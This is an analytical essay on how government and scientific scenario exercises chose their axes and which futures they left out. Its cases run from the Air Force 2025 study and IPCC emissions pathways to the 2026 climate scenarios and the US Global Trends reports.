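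That future had a place on the axes. In 2025, power was concentrated in a few states able to dominate others, technology was moving fast, and America bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. This puts 2025 nearest the Star Trek corner, although power was also dispersed enough for the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, to have disrupted world shipping with cheap drones and missiles. The team had discarded that corner because the one story they imagined for it was harmonious and so harmless, but a hostile story would have fitted the same three poles.

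They had reason to think of one. According to the team's own notes, the CIA and the Naval War College had been running war games against a powerful China for three years. The Air Staff's long-range planners were working on a parallel list of possible operating environments and had put a "high end global competitor" at the top. A careful planner could therefore have caught this discarded combination in 1996, and other people in the Air Force already had.

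The technology axis had a different fault. It combined the speed of technical progress with its spread, so fast progress always reached many hands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force 2025* also describes a single axis for the rate of technological change and its distribution. By 2025 cheap drones had spread widely, but one Taiwanese company made most of the world's advanced chips, and a handful of firms trained the leading AI models. The American axis similarly treated the will to lead and the ability to lead as one thing. In 2025 the United States had the world's most powerful armed forces but was arguing bitterly about what it owed its allies.

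The six worlds covered too narrow a range of defence budgets, even though the budget was not an axis. Spending in the target year ran from well below its 1995 level to a little over $300 billion in 1995 dollars, and never exceeded about 2.3% of the economy. The actual budget for 2025 was around $850 billion, or roughly $400 billion in 1995 dollars and nearly 3% of the economy. Every plan built on these worlds assumed the Air Force would have less to spend than it turned out to have.

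The team never made the environment an axis, but it described a warming climate in several worlds, with droughts, floods and fights over water. Planners who read the full text would have encountered the problem but would not have seen it vary independently of everything else.

Other teams did use the worlds to judge real proposals. Analysts scored 43 systems, with separate weights for each of the six futures. In Gulliver's Travails, where today's enemy might be next year's ally, Engelbrecht and colleagues reason that bombing a country's power grid would make little sense, so a new "B-3" bomber would be a low priority. In 2025 the Air Force was buying a new bomber, the B-21, with China in mind. A low priority in one world did not decide whether a bomber would be bought, and the Air Staff had its own list to plan from, so there is no good evidence that discarding the corner changed what the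 Air Force bought. The team nevertheless concluded that its six futures "fully cover" the planning space for US security, though they did not cover even all the corners of its own diagram.

### Four axes at the Coast Guard

The US Coast Guard rescues sailors, polices fisheries and guards ports, and any of these jobs may suddenly grow. In 1998 it began a scenario programme called Long View. The organisers varied four things: the role of the federal government, the strength of the American economy, the seriousness of threats to American society, and demand for maritime services. Each had two possible outcomes, which made 16 possible worlds, and the organisers developed five of them. In one, called "Balkanized America", terrorists struck often and increasingly close to home.

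Later rounds kept this structure but changed the axes. According to Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen*, the second cycle of the successor programme varied the challenge to the power of nation states, the global gap in living standards, American economic competitiveness, and the perception of a serious threat to American security or quality of life. The last axis is about how threatened people feel, so it has no obvious place for a grave danger that hardly anyone has noticed, as was the case in August 2001.

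Four axes with two poles each give 24 pairs of poles from different axes, and five worlds are the fewest that can cover them all. One world puts all four axes at their low pole, and each of the other four puts a different axis at its low pole and the rest at their high one. That still leaves out 11 of the 16 combinations. The U.S. Coast Guard, which credits Schwartz's method, used other criteria. It describes paring down a large collection of outlines to five "compelling, impactful" worlds that presented strong challenges and opportunities. For the next cycle, its executive leadership was to choose the final five. Leaders who pick worlds for their difficulty can repeat the Air Force's mistake, although they can at least see from the longer list of 16 what they are turning down.

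The Coast Guard did not need Long View's scenarios to think of terrorism. A separate U.S. Coast Guard outlook to 2020, written as a single forecast before the attacks of September 2001, already expected terrorism to spill onto the seaways and adversaries to exploit ports "in unconventional ways". A scenario like Balkanized America could add a chance to work through how the service would respond. Scoblic, in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, studied 23 years of the programme to learn how such work takes root and influences strategy, and its survival for that long suggests that the service found it useful.

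CNAS (2022), published by a Washington think tank, reports that after the attacks the Coast Guard updated the scenario programme for its new needs and renamed it Evergreen in 2003. It also cites a 2020 finding by RAND, a research institute, that the service's foresight work was weakly linked to its planning. If so, the choice of axes affected the Coast Guard's decisions less than the care taken in choosing them would suggest.

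*Alternative Futures and Army Force Planning* (Nichiporuk, 2005), a RAND study looking to the 2025 era, varied still more trends, combining geopolitics, economics, demographics, technology and the environment into six futures. With five axes, six futures can be enough to include every combination of poles for any two axes. But the study also ranked its futures from best to worst, with a world led by the United States at one end and anarchy at the other. Such a ranking makes it tempting to let all five trends improve or worsen together, yet the difficult futures for an army are often mixed, such as a prosperous world with a dangerous rival.

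### Fifteen disasters, twelve of them terrorist

After 2001 the federal government also used scenarios to decide what police forces, fire services and hospitals should be able to do. A group of agencies led by the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios. The group listed catastrophes instead of choosing axes and crossing them. The scenarios came from a counterterrorism tradition. An official overview quoted in SourceWatch's *National Planning Scenarios* traces such scenarios to a 1995 presidential directive on terrorism.

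Twelve of the 15 scenarios in the original *National Planning Scenarios* described terrorist attacks with nuclear, chemical, biological and other weapons. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The group wanted the fewest scenarios that would reveal a broad range of needs, and it tried to make each one widely useful. The scenarios generally named no location, and planners could scale the impacts up or down to suit a town or a large city.

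These choices mattered because officials based preparedness planning on the scenarios. *HSPD-8* (2005), an official one-page chart, shows the steps. Officials used the scenarios to list the tasks that someone would have to perform, eventually about 1,600. They then derived the capabilities that federal, state, local and tribal bodies would be expected to develop and maintain. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Preparedness System* puts the number of capabilities at 36. The scenarios also guided training, exercises and federal grants, so their content was important to local fire chiefs seeking money.

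Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the mix of scenarios skewed the capability list towards terrorism at the expense of other threats. They make the point in passing, to support a different way of choosing scenarios, and do not compare the list with one drawn from another mix. The claim is still plausible, because the official documents describe the scenarios as the foundation for both identifying capabilities and setting target levels. The skew may have been worse in the target levels than in the list. Evacuation, emergency shelter and working radios are useful in almost any disaster, so they would probably have been listed whatever the mix. But how many decontamination units or boats a city needs depends much more on which disasters the planners have in mind.

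Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, six months after the date on the chart. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios, so the flood shows that listing a disaster does little by itself to protect a city. Katrina is poor evidence for or against the scenarios, though, because the capability list was too new to have changed much in practice.

None of the 15 scenarios was a large industrial accident. One was an explosion at a chlorine tank, but terrorists caused it. Mengesha and colleagues would avoid such gaps by declaring a few two-way axes in advance, including whether anyone intended the harm, and taking a scenario from every combination. This would have added an accidental chlorine explosion to the deliberate one. Both would require much the same ambulances and hospital beds, but preventing the accident takes safety inspectors and engineers, and none of the scenarios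 gave planners a reason to ask whether there were enough of them.

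## The climate panel's emissions scenarios, 1996 to 2026

Climate scientists had a more mechanical need for scenarios than the Air Force or the Coast Guard, because a climate model can calculate future warming only if someone supplies the amount of greenhouse gas that people will emit. Over a century, those emissions depend on population, wealth, technology and politics. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published emissions scenarios in 1990 and 1992 and a much more ambitious set in 2000. Research groups around the world then ran the same few scenarios, so a small writing team's choice of axes affected what many studies could find.

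*Global-Change Scenarios*, a government review by the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, describes two widespread criticisms of the panel's 1992 scenarios. Some critics said the panel had relied on a single model and overlooked recent changes such as the Soviet collapse. Others objected that its best-known scenario let the gap in emissions per person between rich and poor regions widen, which favoured countries already rich. In 1996 the panel's member governments asked for a new set. They wanted several models, a process open to any group with relevant expertise, and scenarios useful for more than climate modelling. They also told the writers to assume no new climate policy.

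The brief's instruction to leave out climate policy produced "policy-free" scenarios, a type that some AI scenario writers have since adopted. The instruction had a sound purpose, because analysts need an estimate of emissions without a carbon tax to work out what the tax would achieve. But before anyone had proposed an axis, it had also ruled out every future in which governments act on climate.

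### Four families of scenarios

Participants in a workshop in April 1997 chose two axes. One was whether the world would mainly value economic prosperity (A) or balance it with ecological concerns (B). The other was whether economies and institutions would keep integrating globally (1) or break up into regions (2). Crossing them gave four families, and the writers set targets for each in 2100:

| Family | Values | World economy | Population | World output | Output per person |
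|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Economic | Global | 7.1 billion | $530 trillion | about $75,000 |
| A2 | Economic | Regional | 15.1 billion | $250 trillion | about $17,000 |
| B1 | Ecological | Global | 7.1 billion | $340 trillion | about $48,000 |
| B2 | Ecological | Regional | 10.4 billion | $235 trillion | about $23,000 |

The second axis, global versus regional, also determines income and population. Both global worlds are rich and have 7.1 billion people, while both regional worlds are poorer and more crowded. The set therefore omits both a fragmented world with a small population and an integrated world with a large one. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* defended this bundling, ruling out a free "modeler's choice" of numbers because the driving forces influence one another. Richer and better educated people do tend to have fewer children. But birth rates have since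 fallen in rich and poor countries alike while trade barriers have risen, so the missing combination of few children and a divided world was not absurd.

Energy technology was not an axis, although it mattered at least as much as the axes the writers chose. Modellers discovered this when they split A1 into variants that ran on coal, on oil and gas, on advanced non-fossil technology (A1T) or on a balance of sources (A1B). According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, changing the technology assumptions alone could spread emissions as widely as large changes in population and economic growth. Yet the best-known scenarios varied energy technology separately in only one of the four families. The modelling teams produced 40 scenarios in all, 14 of which departed from the agreed numbers, mostly on purpose. The IPCC explained that these extra runs brought out uncertainties that the four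 main scenarios had "necessarily compressed".

In all four families, poor regions also catch up with rich ones to some degree. The terms of reference did not demand this, but everyone understood that the new set had to answer the charge that the old scenarios were biased against poor countries. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program objected that planners may also need futures in which some poor regions fail to develop, since those would test institutions hardest. The political complaint about bias was fair, but answering it led the writers to leave out some of the worst futures for the people it was meant to help.

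### What governments changed

The panel's member governments approve its reports, and the approval process changed the set of scenarios. In *Why six baseline scenarios?*, Girod (2006) investigated why the panel went from one baseline scenario (a scenario without climate policy) in 1990 to six in 2000. He interviewed the scenario writers, read the comments that governments and experts had sent in on the drafts, and compared the set with 75 other baseline scenarios. He found no scientific discovery that explained the increase.

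The writers had meant to recommend four scenarios, one from each family, as the minimum anyone should use. At the final plenary, governments raised this to six and merged the coal variant of A1 with the oil and gas variant into a single "fossil-intensive" scenario, A1FI. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, the Saudi delegation requested the merger, and A1FI was essentially the oil and gas variant with revised figures for methane and some other gases. Climate modellers lost little, because the set still included a future with very high emissions, but energy policy planners lost the distinction between a world that runs on coal and one that runs on gas, which would have different exporters, air pollution and options for cutting emissions.

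The plenary also affected the scenarios before it met. Girod found that the writers left them unnamed mainly because they feared that governments would never agree on names. The writers did not agree either, and their suggestions for B2 included "Small Is Beautiful" and "Muddling Through", which seem to describe different worlds. Girod argues that if B1 had been called "sustainability", every user would have seen that it involved considerable government intervention.

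B1 shows how hard it is to write a scenario without climate policy. In October 1998 the team dropped several B variants that contained explicit efforts to cut emissions, and someone proposed dropping B1 too. The team kept it because none of its many policies explicitly limited greenhouse gases. By that reasoning, a scenario in which a government closes coal plants to clean the air still counts as free of climate policy. Girod concluded that emissions in B1 and A1T were too low for a world without intervention. A minister who took these scenarios at face value could have thought that emissions might fall without much effort.

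The writers also declined to say which scenarios were more likely. Critics warned that less informed people would then judge the likelihoods instead, and users did become selective. Most later climate modelling used only A2 and B2, sometimes with A1B, according to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program. A1FI was in the set but mostly ignored, while B2 was likely to be used heavily because its emissions were near the middle, even though its story was the least developed of the four.

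Governments also relied on small samples of scenarios. The first US national assessment of climate impacts involved about two thousand experts and other participants. When it chose its main climate projections in mid-1998, only two climate models met most of its requirements. Both had been run with only the middle emissions scenario from 1992, so teams studying farms, forests and coasts could not compare different levels of emissions. Later national studies used the panel's axes. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes Finnish scenarios of society, climate, sea level and air pollution that used the panel's 2000 scenarios as their common framework.

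### How to score a combination

For its 2000 scenarios, the panel relied on discussion to decide which developments belonged together. Cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, replaces part of that discussion with arithmetic. Experts judge how each factor affects each other factor, one pair at a time, and a computer then checks which combinations are consistent with their judgments.

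Take an invented example with three factors. Income can be high or low, the population large or small, and energy fossil or clean. Experts score each influence from −3 (strongly discourages) to +3 (strongly encourages):

| Influence of... | on high income | on a large population | on fossil energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | | −2 | −1 |
| Large population | −2 | | +1 |
| Fossil energy | +1 | 0 | |

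To keep the table short, we assume that opposites have opposite effects. If high income scores −1 for fossil energy, it scores +1 for clean energy, and low income scores +1 for fossil energy.

The next combination to test is a rich world with a small population and fossil energy. Each energy type's score is the sum of the influences of income and population. High income gives fossil energy −1, and a small population, as the opposite of a large one, also gives it −1. Fossil energy therefore scores −2 and clean energy +2. Income and population both favour clean energy, so the combination contradicts itself by a margin of 4.

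The same check applies to income and population. A small population adds 2 to the score for high income and fossil energy adds 1, so high income fits with a total of 3. High income adds 2 to the score for a small population, so a small population fits as well. The inconsistency score of the whole combination is its worst margin, in this case 4. A score of 0 means that no factor would fit better with a different outcome.

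Two of the eight combinations score 0. One is a rich world with few people and clean energy, and the other is a poor world with many people and fossil energy. Suppose the experts change one number and decide that high income encourages fossil energy (+1), because rich people drive and fly more. The two influences on energy then cancel out in both the rich world with few people and the poor world with many people, so either kind of energy is consistent in each. The number of consistent futures rises from two to four, and one of the new ones is rich and fossil-fuelled.

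The result depends entirely on the judgments, and a consistent combination is not necessarily a likely one. But critics can see each judgment, change it and rerun the calculation. They can also discover futures that the experts had not imagined but that follow from the experts' own beliefs.

### Too few coal-heavy futures

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied the method to the scenarios of 2000. They broke the storylines down into factors, scored every possible combination for consistency and checked where the published ones ranked. The four main storylines varied widely, and the published set included too few highly carbon-intensive futures, even though such futures were consistent.

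In an earlier account of the same research, in *Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer reported that some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the 2000 report, scored as perfectly consistent. They stayed highly consistent when Schweizer altered the judgments. The low-emission A1T scenarios became much more consistent if the judgments gave global environmental policy a bigger role. That agrees with Girod's view, based on interviews and comparisons with other scenarios, that A1T was never really free of policy.

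Early evidence seemed to support the finding. Carbon dioxide emissions grew by 30% in the decade before 2011, and coal use by nearly 50%. Some researchers complained that none of the main scenarios had captured Asia's abrupt shift to rapid growth fuelled by coal. Others compared the scenarios with data for 1990 to 2000 and with newer projections, and found them largely consistent except for population growth in some regions. The two assessments are compatible because the 1990 to 2000 data ended just before the coal boom began. The boom did not last, and emissions growth flattened in the 2010s. The gap in the 2000 set was real, but it would have seemed more serious in 2008 than it does now.

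### Axes made of difficulties

For the next set, researchers chose axes of a different kind. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, or SSPs, which replaced the 2000 storylines, vary how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate:

| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium |
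| SSP3, regional rivalry | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4, inequality | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Harder | Easier |

The older axes were causes, such as globalisation, and the modellers worked out what followed from them. The newer axes measure difficulty, which is a result, so the designers had to work backwards to its causes. This ties the scenarios closely to decisions, because each pathway presents a government with a different problem. But quite different worlds can be equally difficult, and each corner of the grid holds only one scenario, so the others are left out.

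Schweizer had suggested that cross-impact balance could help build the new scenarios, and researchers tried it while the design was still open. They asked 74 experts which factors would matter most for the two difficulties, and 25 replied in time. The researchers used the answers to select 13 factors, including income, population, extreme poverty, the quality of government and the carbon intensity of energy. Each could follow a low, medium or high trend, which makes 3¹³ or 1,594,323 combinations. The method also required 1,404 judgments about how the factors affect one another. Another 19 people supplied these, each covering only a part.

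The researchers kept the 1,000 most consistent combinations and placed them on the grid. All five regions contained some, which supports the design. But 850 lay on the diagonal, where the difficulties of mitigation and adaptation are both low, both medium or both high. Worlds like SSP4 and SSP5, where one is easy and the other hard, were much rarer. Poor government was the factor that most clearly made adaptation difficult, and energy models seldom represent it.

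The published story for the SSP5 corner describes only one kind of future that fits there, with rapid technological progress and high economic growth. In the combinations that the computer found in the same corner, current trends mostly continued, and weak innovation kept energy dirty. Emissions would be hard to cut in both cases, but a government would need to redirect invention in the published SSP5 and encourage it in the computer's combinations.

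The survey's 13 factors include neither war nor trade, although the split between global integration and regional fragmentation had been one of the two axes in 2000. Only a third of the experts replied, nearly all of them from the same research community, so not much can be concluded from what they left out.

### The missing future without growth

In all five pathways the world economy keeps growing to the end of the century. The same was true of the four scenario families from 2000. Even in the poorest of them, world output by 2100 was more than ten times its 1990 level. Advocates of degrowth, who want rich countries to produce and consume less, object that this leaves out the future they propose. Other critics say that gaps in income and energy use between rich and poor countries persist in many of the scenarios the panel has assessed.

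Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) reply to the charge of unfairness in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out the newest scenarios. They say their job is to supply climate models with emissions and land use. Those models respond to global totals but not consistently to who does the emitting. Many different societies could produce the same emissions, and they encourage other researchers to explore those societies.

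The same reply would serve against the degrowth critics, and it is a good one for climate science, since a shrinking economy and a growing one with clean energy can warm the planet equally. It is weaker for policy, because researchers also use the pathways to study how countries might cut emissions. In the new set, every scenario that limits warming involves removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, puts the total by 2150 at between 655 billion and 2,360 billion tonnes. Slower growth may well be a worse choice than carbon removal, but a government that looks only at these scenarios cannot check, because they only let it compare different amounts of removal.

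### How the highest pathway became the expected one

Climate modellers needed scenarios before the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) were ready, so in 2011 researchers gave them four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs. These differ along a single axis, radiative forcing, which is the extra energy that human emissions trap in the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. The four levels in 2100 are 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5.

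RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways and the only one that assumed no climate policy. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, report that it stood at roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. The designers had in effect tied two uncertainties together, so that a world without policy always had extremely high emissions. Anyone who wanted to show what climate policy would prevent had no moderate no-policy scenario to use as a baseline, so RCP8.5 was the obvious choice.

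Some research papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were the likely result of doing nothing. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped design these scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that it has "never been a likely outcome". The mistake was easier to make because emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s. Since then they have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

Critics of RCP8.5 focused on coal. In 2017 two scientists calculated that the scenario required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Defenders answered that some dangers appear only at high levels of warming and should be studied. They also pointed out that a warming planet may itself release carbon dioxide and methane, so lower human emissions could have a similar effect. These are good reasons to keep an extreme scenario as a test, but not to treat it as a forecast.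 A sea wall that withstands RCP8.5 is probably high enough, but using the scenario as the baseline for estimating the benefits of climate policy will probably overstate them.

In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused federal agencies of misleading the public by using RCP8.5. A year later he announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. This was false. The panel had made no such admission, and it did not produce the new scenarios. A group convened by the World Climate Research Programme, another UN-backed body, coordinates them. But RCP8.5's designers share the order's narrower complaint that nobody should present the scenario as a likely outcome.

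Today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of this fall in expected warming to real progress, and the rest to a starting point that was never very likely. Schweizer and Kriegler found that the set of 2000 had too few carbon-heavy futures, but ten years after it appeared, researchers were relying too heavily on one such future.

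### The central banks' empty quadrant

Central banks, whose concern is whether banks and insurers could fail, arranged the climate pathways on their own axes. In 2020 the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, published a grid with physical risk on one axis and transition risk on the other. Physical risk is the risk of losses from floods, heat and storms. Transition risk is the risk of losses from the move away from fossil fuels, for example when a sudden carbon tax makes a coal company worthless.

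At first, only three of the four quadrants had scenarios. In an "orderly" transition both risks are fairly low, in a "disorderly" one governments act late and abruptly, and in a "hot house world" they do little and the climate deteriorates. The fourth quadrant, "too little, too late", combined high risks of both kinds. It had a name but no scenario until 2023, when the network added one called "Fragmented World".

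In the meantime, supervisors ran tests without a scenario that combined a costly transition with severe warming. The Bank of England's 2021 exercise, for example, asked banks and insurers how they would fare under early action, late action and no additional action. The missing combination was plausible, given how unevenly countries were acting. The test did not set firms' capital requirements, which limited the harm from the omission. Still, the network had left this combination, the most dangerous in its own grid, without a scenario for three years.

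### The scenarios of 2026

The newest scenarios abandon the rule of 1996. Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design in April 2026, after consulting some 80 advisers and holding several rounds of review. There is no longer a world without climate policy. The main axis is now policy itself, which countries may reverse, freeze or strengthen, and several scenarios also vary when they do it. The warming figures are Hausfather's central estimates from a simple climate model:

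| Scenario | What happens | Pathway | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back climate policies | SSP3 | 3.3°C |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | SSP5 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | SSP2 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | SSP2 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | SSP2 | 1.8°C |
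| Low-to-Negative | Cuts come later, followed by heavy carbon removal | SSP2 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | SSP1 | 1.6°C |

Making policy an axis fixes the flaw that made RCP8.5 so easy to misread, and researchers can now compare stronger policies with existing ones. The designers also state that High is not "business as usual" and that Medium is not the most likely outcome. The warning about Medium may not help much, because Medium lies in the middle and continues present policy, and Shell's managers used to pick that sort of scenario as the forecast.

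The scenarios still omit some futures. None uses SSP4, the unequal world in which cutting emissions is easier than adapting. More seriously, none includes harm from climate change. In High, the planet warms by more than 3°C with no effect on harvests, economic growth or energy use. Van Vuuren and colleagues left out the harm deliberately, because other researchers will use the results to calculate it and would otherwise count it twice. They add that present models could include only some of the damage. These reasons are sensible, but the omission matters most in High, where the damage would be greatest. A society that has lost much of its farmland might burn less fuel because it is poorer, or it might be unable to afford cleaner energy.

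Computing time limited how many such gaps the designers could fill. Climate models need so much of it that each extra scenario has to displace something else. They are also slow. In the previous round, the last climate simulations came five years after the first work on emissions, and some of the projected years had already passed by then.

It is harder to judge whether the new range is too narrow. Hausfather calculates that the top scenarios of the three previous generations led to between 4.6°C and 4.9°C of warming by 2100. The new High scenario leads to 3.3°C, with about half the cumulative emissions of SSP5-8.5. Cheap solar power, wind and batteries are good reasons to lower the top of the range. The models will also show more of the uncertainty about how the planet responds, because most will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air, whereas earlier rounds set that amount in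 advance. Even in Hausfather's simpler model, High has a 5% chance of exceeding 4.4°C. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that the real future may lie outside their range.

Critics say the top of the range is still too high. *The apocalypse machine rolls on*, from the conservative American think tank AEI, argues that the designers chose emissions levels first and looked for plausible assumptions afterwards. The criticism has some merit, since High assumes burning considerably more fossil fuel than companies could profitably extract today from known deposits, though less than the total that geologists think exists. But modelling teams reached similar emissions from two very different worlds, the divided SSP3 and the fast-growing SSP5, so High does not depend on one contrived story.

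Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, is more worried about how people will use the set, and predicts that they will bring RCP8.5 back into climate science and policy under the guise of the new scenarios. In the extended runs of the High scenario, temperatures keep rising after 2100 towards those of the old extreme scenarios, but later, so a careless author could quote them without giving the date.

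## The US Global Trends reports whose target years have passed, published 1997 to 2008

The National Intelligence Council wrote the Global Trends reports mainly for the president of the United States, whereas the climate panel wrote for thousands of researchers. The council describes itself as a "center of strategic thinking" serving the president and senior policymakers (quoted in Common Dreams, 2008). According to the introduction to its *Global Trends*, it published a report every four years from 1997, for policymakers early in each administration. The edition for 2015 came out in December 2000, between George W. Bush's election and his inauguration, and the edition for 2025 in November 2008, the month Barack Obama won.

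The target years of the first four editions have passed. The council seldom drew axes, so readers have to infer which uncertainties distinguished one story from another.

### 2010: trends without scenarios

*Global Trends 2010* (1997) grew out of conferences that the council and a military research institute held in autumn 1996 with academics, journalists, business people and officials. The main drafter, Barry Lowenkron, organised it around six trends: population, income per person, food, communications, energy and military technology. The participants discussed alternative scenarios, but the council published none. The council wanted to identify the most likely consequences of each trend and declined to "forecast" surprises, on the grounds that sharp breaks with the past are rare.

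That decision meant the brief itself ruled out surprises, although here the same body commissioned and wrote the report. The exclusion soon caused trouble. The council circulated the report privately in February 1997 and reissued it to the public in November, adding that the year's events had supported its judgements. One judgement was that East Asia's growth would continue, but Thailand's currency had collapsed in July, and South Korea asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue in November.

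The analysts correctly expected Saddam Hussein to be gone from Iraq by 2010, Russia to try to rebuild a sphere of influence over its neighbours, and China to preoccupy Washington. They were wrong to expect military tension in Korea to end within 15 years, and wrong that no global movement would emerge to threaten American interests. Osama bin Laden had publicly declared war on American forces in Saudi Arabia in August 1996, shortly before the conferences. He had few followers then, so it would be harsh to blame the analysts for missing him, but they had ruled out any threat of that kind.

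### 2015: four worlds and a box of shocks

The next edition did have scenarios. In autumn 1999 the council, the State Department and the CIA brought several dozen specialists to two workshops, one to identify the forces that would drive change and one to write four futures. A dozen further conferences fed into the main text. The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2015* (2000) lists seven drivers: population, natural resources, technology, the world economy, governance, conflict and the role of the United States. The four scenarios fill a short appendix:

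| Scenario | World economy | United States | Great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive Globalization | Grows by about 4% a year, and most people benefit | Leads | At peace |
| Pernicious Globalization | Elites thrive, but most people gain nothing | Disengages after a downturn | China and Russia risk breaking up |
| Regional Competition | Grows fairly fast in three rival regions | Keeps its lead over Europe and Japan | Compete without fighting |
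| Post-Polar World | Divides into protectionist regions | Stagnates and withdraws troops from Europe and Asia | China and Japan come close to war |

The council grouped the four scenarios in two pairs. The first two have a global economy and differ in who benefits from it, while the other two have a regional economy and differ in whether rivalry turns military. This structure is a branching tree, which covers fewer combinations than a grid because each second distinction applies to only one branch. No scenario combined a closely connected, growing world economy with military rivalry between strong great powers. By 2015 that was roughly the position of the United States and China, which traded more than half a trillion dollars of goods a year while their armed forces planned for a war over Taiwan.

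The scenarios are also not always internally consistent. In the narrative for Pernicious Globalization, rich countries keep growing, but in the accompanying table, an American downturn leads to economic stagnation. An official testing a plan against this scenario could have assumed either growth or stagnation.

Population grows by the same one billion in all four scenarios because the council had "fairly high confidence" in its demographic projections. Its projected world total of 7.2 billion was close to the actual figure. But the analysts expected AIDS to cut South Africa's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million by 2015, and it rose to about 55 million. One reason was wider access to antiretroviral drugs, which the council didn't vary between scenarios.

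Elsewhere in the report, a box headed "Significant Discontinuities" lists eight developments that the main analysis did not expect. Most are missing from the scenarios or play only a small part in them:

| Possibility in the box | What happened | In a scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Violent upheavals in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia | Egypt's president fell in 2011, and both monarchies survived | No |
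| A terrorist coalition with weapons of mass destruction | Al-Qaeda attacked in 2001 without such weapons | Partly |
| An epidemic or climate damage that unites the world | Covid-19 came in 2020 and did not unite it | Only as a spur to technology |
| Crisis in a key state such as Iran or Nigeria | Iraq and Syria fell into civil war | Only in other countries |
| A powerful movement against globalisation | Britain voted to leave the EU, and Donald Trump won, in 2016 | Partly, in Europe and East Asia |
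| An alliance of China, India and Russia | China and Russia drew closer, and India kept its distance | No |
| Collapse of the alliance with Europe | It held through 2015 | Yes, in weaker form |
| An Asian Monetary Fund that weakens the IMF | China founded a development bank in 2015 | Partly |

Listing a shock in the box is much less useful than including it in a scenario, because officials learn from the box only that someone thought of the shock. The Arab uprisings of 2011 are the clearest example. Besides the line about Egypt, the analysts wrote that the "sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" might change the outcome in individual Middle Eastern countries. That describes Cairo eleven years later well, but no scenario developed the idea.

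Global Trends 2015, published nine months before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, forecast that indirect methods, whether used by states or by others, would dominate threats to the American homeland. It also discussed how city and state governments would deal with a biological attack. The Washington Times (2012) was therefore too harsh in reporting that the edition did not mention the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. In the Pernicious Globalization scenario, terrorism against targets linked to the United States increases and hastens the rich countries' withdrawal from the developing world. After 2001, however, the United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. A reader of the scenario could have taken the terrorist threat seriously and still prepared for the wrong American response.

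The reports did better with the financial crisis of 2008. They listed the danger of a long American downturn if foreigners lost confidence in the economy, given its trade deficit and low savings. A stagnant American economy also sets off the Post-Polar World scenario. The real crisis began with mortgages, but the scenario was still a useful test of whether a policy could survive such a downturn.

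In a 2015 essay published by SMA, Gregory Treverton, then chair of the council, judged that the edition had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. For example, it forecast that the world economy would return to the growth rates of the 1960s.

### 2020: four forces, one at a time

For *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), the council held six seminars on five continents. Mathew Burrows led the writing of the report, which presented its four scenarios as fiction. In "Davos World", Asian growth makes globalisation less Western. In "Pax Americana", American dominance survives and shapes a new order. In "A New Caliphate", a religious movement challenges Western values. In "Cycle of Fear", worry about deadly weapons leads governments to impose intrusive security measures.

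Each scenario emphasizes one force and leaves the other three in the background. Readers could therefore imagine a caliphate, or an America tired of policing the world, but no scenario combined the two. They would have needed to consider both in 2014, when the Islamic State seized Mosul less than three years after American troops had left Iraq and Obama was reluctant to send them back.

The caliphate scenario still deserves credit. Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* points out that the caliphate gains ground online and in ungoverned parts of the Muslim world, and that Olympic athletes and a senator's daughter pledge allegiance to it. But its founder, a young preacher moderate enough for the pope to approach, is nothing like the leaders of the Islamic State. The scenario could have prepared officials for online recruitment, but hardly for an army that captured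 cities.

Defense One also credits the analysts with foreseeing strained alliances and a relative decline in American influence. In a fictional diary entry dated September 2020, a UN secretary-general complains about "America Firster" groups that want her organisation out of New York. But the complaint is a background detail in a story about American leadership, and the analysts expected populist leaders mainly in Latin America and Asia. They considered too narrow a range of political outcomes for rich democracies.

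The analysis was also too narrow for Russia. The analysts thought Moscow was unlikely to reassert control over former Soviet states because Russia's shrinking and unhealthy population would limit its power. They assumed that a weak Russia would be restrained, but it invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its economy was smaller than Italy's.

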